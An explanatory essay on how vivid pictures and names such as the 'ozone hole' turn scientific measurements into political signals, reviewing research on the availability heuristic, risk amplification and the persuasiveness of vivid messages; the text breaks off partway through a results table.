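# How vivid images and names turn measurements into political signals

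## What turns a measurement into a political signal

Scientists sometimes discover a hazard by calculation, years before it has hurt anyone. The first measurements that confirm the calculation tend to be columns of figures that few people outside the field read. In a handful of well-known cases, somebody then turned the figures into a picture or named the hazard, and governments acted within a few years. The picture may have caused the action, as popular histories often say, but that claim has several parts, and each needs its own evidence.

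The best-known case concerns the ozone layer, and it takes a little chemistry to see why the problem was so hard to act on.

### The ozone layer and the warning of 1974

Ozone is a gas with three oxygen atoms per molecule, one more than ordinary oxygen. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 km above the ground. "The ozone layer" usually means the part where ozone is most concentrated, between about 15 and 35 km. Even near the peak, there are only a few thousand ozone molecules in every billion molecules of air, according to *What is ozone, how is it formed*, an explainer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), so the word "layer" suggests something more solid than what is there. This thin gas still absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, a harmful band of ultraviolet light. According to NOAA's *Why do we care about atmospheric ozone?*,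 more UV-B at the ground raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts and can damage crops.

*History of the study of atmospheric ozone*, by the NASA scientist Richard Stolarski, dates the first regular ozone measurements to the 1920s, when G. M. B. Dobson invented a spectrometer that stations around the world still use. The instrument compares the strength of sunlight at ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs to different degrees, to give a single number for all the ozone overhead. One Dobson unit (DU) equals a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at 0 °C and normal surface pressure. The average over the Earth is roughly 300 DU, or 3 mm, which NASA compares to two stacked pennies. Dobson found that the amount over Oxford changed from day to day and with the seasons, and measurements from more of his instruments showed that it varied with the weather across Europe. Such variation can make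 a slow decline hard to detect for a long time.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers used as refrigerants and as propellants in spray cans. Annual sales of CFC-powered cans had reached 2.3 billion by 1968, according to the teaching site Visionlearning. CFCs suited these uses because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland worked out where such a gas must end up. Rain does not wash it out, and they could find nothing in the lower air that breaks it down quickly, so it drifts upward until, at 20 to 40 km, ultraviolet light splits the molecule and frees a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

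Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged by the two reactions and can repeat them. Each cycle turns one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a large amount of ozone.

Chemists already knew that chlorine destroys ozone. Stolarski recalls a colleague telling him in 1972, "Chlorine destroys ozone. Everybody knows that!" The new finding was that industry was releasing it in large quantities. Molina and Rowland calculated that the two main CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and, if releases continued at the same rate, would build up to 10 to 30 times their existing level. The gases also take a long time to rise. Molina and Rowland warned that any ozone loss observed from this source would probably keep getting worse for a while, and that recovery could take as long as the gases' lifetimes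 even after emissions fell.

Nobody could name a person whom CFCs had harmed, and there was nothing to photograph. The cost of acting would fall at once on particular firms, while the benefit would be cancers prevented decades later in people no one could identify. It was easy to dismiss the theory as speculation. Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer* (2021) quotes the chairman of DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, calling it "utter nonsense".

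Measurements could not settle the matter quickly either. The theory predicted that most of the loss would occur at around 40 km, where there is relatively little ozone. By the mid-1980s, Stolarski writes, the expected drop in total ozone was still too small to distinguish from natural variation. A government that waited to detect the damage before acting would therefore be accepting much more of it.

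The theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer had some political force by itself. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences judged that it had strong support, and in 1978 the United States, Canada and Norway banned CFCs in aerosol sprays, after many consumers had given them up. Progress then stalled for years, according to Works in Progress.

### Three cases

In 1985 three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that the October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by 40 per cent by 1984. The loss was far larger than anyone had predicted. NASA's satellite data confirmed it and showed that it covered an area the size of a continent. The public saw the loss in false-colour maps, in which the mapmaker chooses a colour for each range of ozone values, and came to know it as the "ozone hole". The maps and the name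 are credited with leading to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that began the phase-out of CFCs. Works in Progress, for example, writes that the imagery of a growing hole put pressure on governments and industry.

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some wider than the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. Astronomers had long calculated that comets and asteroids must sometimes hit planets, and now people could watch it happen. The marks became known as scars, and they are credited with prompting the American programme to find the large asteroids that pass near the Earth.

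The temperature graph appeared at the end of the same decade. A group led by the climate scientist Michael Mann estimated past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere from tree rings and other natural records. Their graph showed a long, nearly level stretch followed by a sharp rise in the twentieth century, and it became known as the "hockey stick" for its shape. It is usually said to have built public support for cutting greenhouse gases, and in particular for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty whose text governments had agreed in 1997, before the graph appeared.

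### Measurement, signal, salience, vividness

A measurement is a recorded quantity, such as the amount of ozone above Halley Bay on one day. A signal is an observation that people treat as news about how dangerous something is. The same figure can therefore be a signal to an atmospheric chemist but not to a minister.

Salience is how strongly something holds attention compared with whatever else competes for it. Something is vivid if it is concrete, easy to picture, emotionally interesting and close at hand. Either can occur without the other, though people tend to confuse them. A vivid photograph has little salience in a week when a war breaks out, and a dull statistic can dominate the news if an election depends on it.

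The strength of a signal does not follow from the amount of harm. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) start from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone. The accident still devastated the company that owned the plant, and it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and stronger public opposition to nuclear power. They contrast it with indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, hazards that experts had documented well but the public took rather calmly.

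According to lecture slides from Decision Research, an Oregon institute that studies how people judge risk, the attention a mishap gets depends on its signal value, which is how much people treat it as new information about the chance of similar or worse mishaps. The slides' examples are the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On this view, the public reaction to Three Mile Island was not necessarily foolish, because an accident that kills nobody can still reveal that operators understand their machine less well than they had claimed.

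### What an observation is worth and how much notice it gets

It is tempting to infer that an observation which changed many minds must have been strong evidence, or that one which nobody noticed must have been weak. Neither follows. How much an observation should change a careful person's estimate is a question about probability, and there is a standard way to put it. Take a hypothesis, ask how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false, and divide:

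new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if true ÷ probability if false)

If the observation is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds should barely change. Whether the observation makes a good picture is not part of the formula.

Strong evidence can be very dull, even when it only requires sorting old tables in a new way. In the late 1980s a panel of some thirty scientists spent a year studying whether ozone was also falling outside Antarctica. One researcher had reported a rapid decline in satellite data, but the panel concluded that most of the apparent decline came from the instrument wearing out in orbit. Meanwhile Rowland and his student Neil Harris went back to the records of ground stations, many of which had taken regular readings with Dobson's spectrometer since 1957, and sorted them by season. Stolarski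 reports that the winter readings showed a significant decline at many stations in the far north. Separate stations would be unlikely to show the same pattern over some thirty years if ozone were holding steady, so this was good evidence that the problem had spread well beyond the South Pole.

The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026, by contrast, made a striking map but is weak evidence about where the ozone layer is heading. NOAA (2026) ranked it seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average extent of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, more than twice the area of the United States. The scientists who measured the hole attributed its size to weather, specifically an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that confines the cold air where ozone is destroyed. They still expect the layer to recover later this century, though a reader could easily conclude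 from the hole's size that the layer was failing again. A year earlier the hole had been the fifth smallest since 1992, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Ozone-depleting gases last for decades and do not change that much in a year, so most of the swing must have another cause.

Some invented figures show why the 2026 map is only weak evidence that the ozone layer's recovery has stalled. Suppose a hole of that size appears one year in ten while the layer is recovering, and two years in ten if the recovery has stalled. The hole is then twice as likely under a stall, so someone who had put the chance of a stall at 5 per cent (odds of 1 to 19) should raise it to a little under 10 per cent (odds of 2 to 19), a much smaller change than the map seems to warrant. The amount of chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere is a better guide. It has fallen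 by about a third since its peak around 2000, according to Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026).

Vivid observations can still be strong evidence, but maps that look much alike can differ enormously in how much they show. A very similar map was strong evidence in the mid-1980s. NASA draws the edge of the ozone hole at 220 Dobson units because observers had found no lower value over Antarctica before 1979, and a whole region below that line was very improbable unless something new was destroying ozone.

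### From measurement to decision

Roughly seven steps separate an instrument reading from a law. Their order can vary, and a name sometimes comes before a picture.

1. Measurement. Somebody records the quantity, and the record has to be sound. In 1958 a French station in Antarctica reported 110 to 120 DU by a photographic method, values as low as those of a modern ozone hole. NOAA considers them unreliable, because Dobson instruments at several other Antarctic stations found nothing of the kind that year.
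2. Display. Somebody puts the figures into a form that others can take in, and chooses the colours and the scale. NASA's maps use purple and blue for the least ozone.
3. Name. Somebody finds a word for it. "Ozone hole", by NOAA's account, began as a description of the very low values around the pole in satellite images. The air there still contains ozone.
4. Spread. Journalists, campaigners and officials pass the picture and the name along, and may alter them on the way. Fakti.bg's headline announced a record in 2026, when the hole at its largest was about 90 per cent of the size of the one in 2000, as CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) makes clear.
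5. Attention. People notice, and for a time they think about this and neglect something else.
6. Demand. Voters, experts, firms or other governments ask for something definite. Worry does not always get this far.
7. Decision. A government or a company commits itself to act.

Kasperson and colleagues describe the middle of this sequence in more detail. In their account, information about a risk passes through "stations", including the scientist who assesses it, the news media, campaign groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station filters and interprets the information, attaches values to it and passes on a changed version. The researchers suggest that adding or removing symbols may be the most powerful single way to strengthen or weaken a message, which would give pictures and names considerable influence. They offered this framework as a set of hypotheses for later research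 to test.

An agency can filter out some risks during its assessment, before any image or headline appears. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was anxious about food and groundwater at the time, and the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water but nothing about the air.

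A claim that an image changed policy has to hold at each of these seven steps. The picture must have reached the people who mattered, held their attention when the bare figures would not have, and led them to ask for something they would not otherwise have asked for, and the decision must have answered that demand. A famous picture followed by a treaty is not enough to show this. The whole chain is also less certain than it feels, because someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the six links between the steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 53 per cent sure of them all (0.9^6).

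The measurement may also have influenced the decision without the picture. Scientists brief officials directly, and some officials can understand the data from a table without a map. If a decision came about this way, the measurement changed policy and the picture was incidental. The aerosol bans of 1978 came seven years before either the picture or the measurement of ozone loss.

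## How people judge a risk from the examples they can recall

Few people know how common house fires are, so when asked, they think of the fires they have heard about. In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this habit the availability heuristic, which people use whenever they estimate a frequency or a probability by how easily examples or associations come to mind. This rule of thumb usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

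People can sense how easily examples would come to mind without actually recalling them. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's ten studies, 28 people had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across sixteen categories, the average guesses had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers people actually listed (1 would be a perfect linear match). People judge their own recall quite well, so the errors in the later studies probably come from using it as a guide to the world.

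### Letters and famous names

A typical English text has about twice as many words with K as their third letter as words that begin with K, but words that begin with K are much easier to think of. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about K, L, N, R and V, all of which are more common in third place than in first. 105 of them judged first place more common for most of the letters. The median estimate for every letter was 2 to 1 in favor of first place.

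This famous experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and they chose all five of their test letters from those eight. Most consonants are more common in first place, so someone who had noticed only that pattern would have given the same wrong answers without recalling any words.

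Their experiment with names is harder to explain in other ways. People listened to the names of 19 very famous people of one sex (Richard Nixon or Elizabeth Taylor, for example) and 20 less famous people of the other. One group then wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

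### Ease of recall or amount recalled

People may have judged by how easily the famous names came to mind, which was Tversky and Kahneman's interpretation, or by how many names they remembered, since they remembered about 50% more of the famous ones. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, pointed out that the earlier experiments could not separate the two explanations. If people judge by the amount they recall, a picture influences them only by adding to what they remember. If they judge by ease, one picture that comes to mind at once could outweigh a long list of cases that takes effort to recall.

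Schwarz and colleagues tested whether people judge themselves by how many examples they recall or by how easily the examples come to mind. Forty women at a German university described either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively or unassertively, then rated their own assertiveness. Pretests had shown that six examples were easy to produce and twelve were hard. On a ten-point scale, the women who recalled six assertive examples averaged 6.3, while those who recalled twelve averaged 5.2. With unassertive examples the order reversed, with averages of 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve. The women apparently reasoned that they could not be very assertive if assertive examples were so hard to find.

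In a third experiment, participants heard meditation music that would supposedly affect their memories. When they could attribute the ease or difficulty they felt to the music, the pattern reversed, and twelve assertive examples produced higher ratings than six. This fits the idea that people use ease of recall as information until they have another explanation for it. However, the groups had only nine or ten people each, and the first experiment's result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

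Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies and found a medium-sized ease-of-retrieval effect on average. They estimated that up to a third of it came from publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Even in the experiments closest to the original design, the feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect.

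Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) is much harsher. Of the published tests it collected, 83 per cent were statistically significant, but it estimates that only 8 per cent would have been if researchers had published every test they ran. It also describes two large attempts to repeat the assertiveness experiment, by Yeager and colleagues (about 1,300 people) and Groncki and colleagues (about 660), neither of which found a significant effect.

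The two failed repeats should count for more than dozens of small successes, and unlike the 8 per cent figure, they do not depend on a statistical model that a defender of the effect could dispute. They make it doubtful that ease of recall changes how people judge themselves. It may still matter for subjects on which people have no settled opinion. Replication Index allows this for judgements such as how expensive a shop is. A new hazard is probably more like an unfamiliar shop than like one's own character, but that comparison needs testing before anyone relies on it. The famous-names result holds either way.

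### Misjudged causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how people judge real dangers rather than lists of names. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, they asked people in Oregon about 41 causes of death. Some compared the causes in pairs. Others estimated how many Americans died of each in a year, after hearing one true figure as a guide, either 50,000 deaths in motor vehicle accidents or 1,000 by electrocution. The researchers also counted the deaths reported in 184 days of the local newspaper. The estimates below are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few extreme guesses.

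| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, given the motor vehicle figure | Estimate, given the electrocution figure | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 3,280 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 | 12 |

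People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. This may have nothing to do with memory, because anyone who is unsure and guesses near the middle of the range will make the same error. The availability heuristic more specifically predicts that people will overestimate dramatic causes relative to quiet ones. Asthma killed about twenty times as many people as tornadoes, but one group of respondents estimated nearly equal death tolls, and the other estimated more deaths from tornadoes.

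The size of the error depended on how the researchers asked the question. Suicide was about 30 per cent more common than homicide, but students who compared the two directly judged homicide to be about five times as common as suicide. People who estimated each toll separately put homicide only 13 to 26 per cent higher. Both groups erred in the same direction as the newspaper's coverage, which reported nearly ten times as many homicides as suicides. People could not correct their answers even when they were told the likely causes of their errors and asked to allow for them.

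Many textbooks went on to teach that distorted news distorts beliefs about risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, looked for replications of the study that measured both people's judgements and media coverage, and found only two, one German with 45 participants and one Swiss with 85. He classed 22 of the causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic. The media in all three countries gave dramatic causes too much prominence. But people overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones only in the original American data, and the combined evidence from the three studies favoured no such bias. Further analysis suggested that people judge risks by deaths among those they know and rely little on the news.

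Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, which can miss smaller errors, as he acknowledges, and the two repeat studies were small. His result is still a reason not to assume that whatever the news repeats will shape people's idea of what is common. People may well remember both a story and that it came from a newspaper. When a hazard is new, they have less to correct the story with, because nobody they know has died of that hazard.

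### The recall calculation

Uneven recall can badly mislead someone who relies on it to judge risk. Suppose hazard A has struck 10 times and a person remembers 80 per cent of the cases, perhaps because each one made headlines. Hazard B has struck 40 times, and the same person remembers 10 per cent. They would recall eight cases of A and four of B, and so judge A to be twice as common, although B has struck four times as often.

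A: 10 × 0.8 = 8 cases recalled

B: 40 × 0.1 = 4 cases recalled

A will seem twice as common as B, though it is a quarter as common. The error is a factor of eight, which is the ratio of the two recall rates:

apparent ratio = true ratio × (recall rate for A ÷ recall rate for B)

A person who knew these rates could correct the error by dividing 8 by 0.8 and 4 by 0.1, but people have no good way to tell how much they have forgotten.

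Real differences in recall may be much smaller than this. In the famous-names experiment, people remembered about 65 per cent of the famous names and 42 per cent of the others, so the ratio of famous names to others rose from 0.95 to 1 in the list to nearly 1.5 to 1 in memory. This misled four people in five, but only because the true numbers were almost equal. At the same recall rates, a person would remember six or seven cases of hazard A and about seventeen of hazard B, and would correctly judge B to be more common.

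### Hazards with no cases

A hazard that has never happened leaves no examples to recall, however memorable it would be if it did happen. Someone who went only by remembered cases would have dismissed the warning about CFCs in 1974. People can have similar trouble with the extremes of a familiar danger. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who concluded in 1962 that managers on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently seen as the largest loss worth worrying about.

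Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge events that seem to have no precedent by making up stories that lead from the present to the event. The event seems likely if a compelling story comes to mind and impossible if no plausible one does. They thought many readers would have noticed that a film about an accidental nuclear war made such a war seem more probable for a while. An image, such as a map of thinning ozone, might have the same effect by giving people something to recall when there are no victims to remember.

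The famous-names experiment supports only part of this inference, the claim that people judge numbers partly by what they remember. Tversky and Kahneman said in 1973 that the step from remembered cases to imagined ones was speculation, and none of their ten studies tested it. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) later gave it some support with an invented illness. Students who imagined having easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness, while students who struggled to imagine vague symptoms thought they were less likely to.

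A picture of a measurement may be able to take the place of a remembered case, but this is still conjecture. The students imagined being ill themselves, whereas a false-colour map shows nobody coming to harm and means nothing to a viewer who doesn't know what ozone does. Whether vivid wording and pictures persuade people in general is a separate question. If a picture can serve as the example people recall, it will do so just as well for hazards that never happen.

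### Experience and description

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber asked why global warming frightened so few people. She began by distinguishing people who learn about a risk by living through a series of outcomes from those who read a statement of the odds. People who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, because recent outcomes influence them most and a rare event has usually not occurred recently. When one does occur, they may give it too much weight for a time. Weber also argued that people act on a risk when it alarms them, and that statistics about distant decades seldom alarm anyone.

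Arithmetic explains some of this. Suppose many separate places each have a 1 per cent chance of flooding in any year. After thirty years, about 74 per cent of them (0.99^30) will have had no flood, and residents there who judge by experience will see no danger. In a place that has flooded once, such residents would put the chance at 1 in 30, more than three times too high. A published flood map could have given all of them the correct figure.

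The main criticism rests on the same arithmetic. Much of the gap between experience and description may come from small samples rather than from how people weigh what they have seen, since someone who has never seen a flood has no flood to underweight. Weber's extension to climate change also goes well beyond the laboratory evidence, which comes largely from simple gambles for small sums. And people do sometimes act on a description alone. Many consumers gave up spray cans in the 1970s because of a chemical theory, though changing deodorant was a small sacrifice. However, Pachur's finding that people rely on deaths in their own circle fits Weber's account rather well.

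### Three Mile Island

Availability and learning from experience both concern what one person remembers. People often confuse three other ideas with these two, because a single frightening event can set off all of them at once. The accident at Three Mile Island helps show how they differ.

After the Three Mile Island accident, people who wondered how likely a reactor failure was could easily recall an example. Many also had a scenario in mind from *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant that had opened twelve days earlier. Judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind is called availability. A family that left its home near the plant had learned about the risk from experience, while someone in Oregon who read an engineer's estimate of the odds had learned about it from a description.

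An accident's signal value depends on what it reveals to people, whether or not they can easily recall other accidents. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, reviewed studies in which people rated hazards on many qualities. These qualities fell into two broad groups. One, which Slovic called dread, covers hazards that people feel they cannot control and that could kill many at once. The other, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

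According to Slovic, an accident has more signal value when the hazard has these qualities. The public may learn nothing new about trains from a crash that kills many people, but may see a minor reactor fault as a warning of something much worse. Availability alone would predict the opposite, since people have far more train crashes to remember than reactor accidents.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that studies of this kind correlate averages. Averaging hides the disagreement between individuals, so dread and unfamiliarity look like better predictors than they are for any one person. In the study of causes of death by Lichtenstein and colleagues, for example, the students' averaged comparisons correlated with the true ratios at 0.69, but the median correlation for individual students was only 0.45. It is also unclear whether dread causes opposition or the reverse, because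 a person who already opposes nuclear power may call it dreadful for that reason.

The social amplification framework of Kasperson and colleagues explains the public reaction to Three Mile Island by how reporters, regulators and campaigners passed the news along, rather than by individual psychology. The same psychology can produce a very different public reaction if the news travels differently. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and contaminated a large area. The explosion released far more radioactivity than Three Mile Island did, but the authorities kept it secret and there was no national outcry.

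This framework is very hard to contradict because it counts a strong public reaction as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. The word "amplification" also suggests a true signal that society distorts. In practice the experts' estimate usually serves as that signal, although the framework counts experts among the stations. Pachur's results count against the simplest version, in which the media exaggerate a risk and the public follows, because his German and Swiss participants did not follow the media.

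Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described a more specific process, the availability cascade, in which each person who voices a fear makes it seem more plausible to the next. Some people join in because they know little and take other people's alarm as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or pretend to agree, to protect their reputations. Campaigners may start the process on purpose. If the reaction to Three Mile Island was a cascade, many people came to fear reactors mainly because their neighbours said they did, and some were less worried in private than they claimed. Social amplification does not require any of this, since many readers can react separately to the same front page.

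Alarm shared by many people is much stronger evidence of danger if they judged the risk separately. Suppose a neighbour is twice as likely to be alarmed if the local plant is dangerous as if it is safe. If ten neighbours each looked into it separately and all became alarmed, their alarm would multiply the odds of danger by 2^10, or 1,024. If nine of them were only repeating the first, their alarm would multiply the odds by 2.

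The main problem with the idea is that a cascade looks much the same from outside as a public that is learning something true. Observers tend to use the label once they have decided that the alarm was excessive, which requires separate evidence about the hazard. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns can do good. The 1970s warning about spray cans was correct, though most of the people who gave them up cannot have checked the chemistry and many presumably followed friends or the news.

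## Whether vivid information persuades

Most people who write advertisements or run campaigns expect a vivid message to persuade better than a plain one. In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross supported this belief by arguing that people pay more attention to vivid information, think about it more and recall it more easily. Many researchers still hold a similar view. Freling et al. (2014), for example, write that people rarely disregard an anecdote that contradicts the statistics, even though the statistics rest on a larger sample and should count for more.

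Experiments support the belief much less than its popularity would suggest.

### What makes information vivid

Most research on vividness uses Nisbett and Ross's definition, which Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. Under this definition, information is vivid if it is likely to hold attention and excite the imagination because it is "emotionally interesting", "concrete and imagery-provoking" and close to the person in some way.

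Emotional interest depends on the audience as well as the information, since news of a factory closing matters most to the people who work there. Concrete information concerns particular things that a reader can picture, such as a bus in a river rather than a rise in road deaths. An event can be close in time or place, or close to the senses, as when someone sees it rather than hears about it. By this definition, a map of ozone over Antarctica is only moderately vivid, because it is easy to picture but shows nobody in danger and depicts a place far from nearly everyone.

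The definition is circular because it describes vividness partly by its effects. If vivid information is whatever tends to hold attention, then it holds attention by definition. Experimenters avoid this problem by changing something specific, such as adding a photograph or replacing abstract words with concrete ones, and measuring the effect.

Vividness is easy to confuse with availability, which is how easily a person recalls examples later. Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment by Shedler and Manis (1986) in which photographs changed both the arguments people could recall and the judgements they made. The analysis suggested that the change in recall had not caused the change in judgement. Vividness also differs from salience, which depends on what else is competing for attention that day. Vividness does not make evidence stronger, since a coloured map has the same likelihood ratio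 as the table of figures behind it.

### Competition for attention

Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". They attributed the mixed results mainly to the many imprecise ways researchers had tried to make information vivid. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, agree that many of the experiments were questionable. Some simply compared a recording with a printed text, and most experimenters never checked whether people found the supposedly vivid version more vivid. But flawed methods cannot fully explain the mixed results. A weak experiment might miss a real effect, but it should not find that vivid messages persuade less, as some did.

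Taylor and Thompson also suggested that laboratories remove the conditions in which vividness matters. Participants in an experiment usually have one thing to read and know that they are supposed to read it. Outside the laboratory, people have many other things to look at, and a vivid message may be more likely to get their attention.

Vividness could make a large difference by attracting more readers, even if it made the message no more persuasive to those who read it. Suppose 1,000 people leaf through a newspaper. Twenty would read a plain report about a hazard and 200 would read a vivid one, and in either case a tenth of the readers would change their minds. The plain report would change two minds and the vivid report twenty. An experimenter who made everybody read one report or the other would find no difference between them.

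Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested this explanation with recorded messages on two social issues. Some listeners knew they were meant to pay attention, while others heard the recording as if by chance. Frey and Eagly expected vivid language to help persuade the second group, but these listeners found the vivid message less persuasive than the plain one and remembered less of it. A second experiment gave the same result. Frey and Eagly suggested that the colourful words and picturesque examples had filled listeners' minds with images that had little to do with the argument.

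This is fairly good evidence that vivid wording does not automatically get the attention of distracted people. It is weaker evidence about competition between many messages, because overhearing one recording is not much like choosing from a page of headlines. Frey and Eagly also varied only the language, so a striking photograph might still have caught people's attention.

### The average effect in 43 experiments

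Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants in total, that compared a vivid message with a plain one. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Experiments included | Effect on attitude (*d*) | Effect on intention to act (*d*) |
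|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without small samples | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that a random person from the vivid group would have a more favourable attitude than a random person from the plain group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Without the outliers, the figure is about 55 per cent.

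The effects remain statistically significant after outliers are removed, and Blondé and Girandola regard their conclusion as unchanged. But the effects shrink to little more than half their original size, which matters for estimating how much a picture can persuade.

All of these averages may also be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out non-significant results that were reported without means and standard deviations. They could use only 27 of the 57 articles that qualified, because the rest lacked the necessary data or weren't available in full. The results were also lopsided in the way that publication bias would produce. A test for this bias fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 for attitude and 0.09 for intention), and Blondé and Girandola concluded that bias was unlikely. That conclusion seems too generous, since such a test can easily miss bias when there are so few experiments.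 A true average of 0.2 or less would fit the evidence well.

The effect also varied widely around the average, and about three quarters of the variation between experiments came from real differences between them rather than from chance. In Frey and Eagly's work, the vivid message did clearly worse (*d* for attitude was −0.46), while in an experiment that compared statistics with personal testimony, the effect on intention was strongly positive (*d* = 2.22).

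Blondé and Girandola looked for conditions that might explain the differences. Vividness had more effect in experiments where people remembered more of the message, as Nisbett and Ross would have predicted, although only eight experiments on attitude had measured recall. It also had more effect on attitude where people reported more positive thoughts. This fits the hypothesis in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) that vividness brings more associated information to mind, which makes the message more or less persuasive depending on whether that information is favourable. A vivid message about nuclear power might remind one person of clean air and another of Chernobyl.

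Vividness also had a greater effect on attitudes for positive topics, such as a product for sale, than for negative ones, such as a disease. The estimated gap was 0.41, larger than the average effect of vividness in the whole collection. Warnings about hazards belong to the negative group, so the overall average probably overstates how much vividness would change attitudes in cases like the ozone layer. However, every experiment that Blondé and Girandola classed as positive used a commercial message, so something else about advertising may explain the gap. They found no clear difference between positive and negative topics in the effect on intentions.

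Personal testimony had an unusually strong effect on what people intended to do, compared with neutral information or statistics, though only five experiments measured this. The result may explain how Freling et al. can be right about anecdotes even if vividness in general does little to persuade. An anecdote gives the reader a story and a person to identify with, which brighter colours or more concrete nouns don't provide.

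Three of the 43 experiments come closest to testing what happens when a picture replaces a scientific figure. Blondé and Girandola had run these three, giving French students health messages with either a scientific diagram or a photograph. The photograph had a medium-sized effect on attitude in the two smaller experiments (0.54 with 93 students and 0.45 with 77) and none in the largest (−0.02 with 142). The average of the three, weighted by precision, is about 0.26. A false-colour map is between a diagram and a photograph, so its effect might be smaller still.

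### Vivid main points and vivid side details

Some of the conflicting results may depend on which part of a message is vivid. Smith and Shaffer compared images that supported the point of a message with images that distracted from it. In their first experiment, 45 students read warnings about smoking, drinking and gaining weight. The plain version stated that alcohol slows a driver's reactions and makes an accident more likely. The supporting version mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", which describes the danger itself. The distracting version stated that alcohol slows reactions "to a snail's pace", which brings to mind a snail rather than the danger.

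Students rated the bloody-accident and snail versions about equally vivid. Those who had read about the accidents later recalled an average of 6.5 arguments, compared with 4.2 for readers of either the snail version or the plain version.

The second experiment tested persuasion with 288 students. The messages gave either strong or deliberately weak reasons why airlines should not tell the public about every terrorist threat. One weak reason was that frightened passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. The images that fit the argument made the threats seem like pranks, with "a zit-faced Bozo" making the calls. The clashing images came from Frey and Eagly's message, which had called the terrorists "foaming martyrs", a description that would presumably make people want to be told about threats. The students then rated the policy from 1 to 9.

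| Version of the message | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
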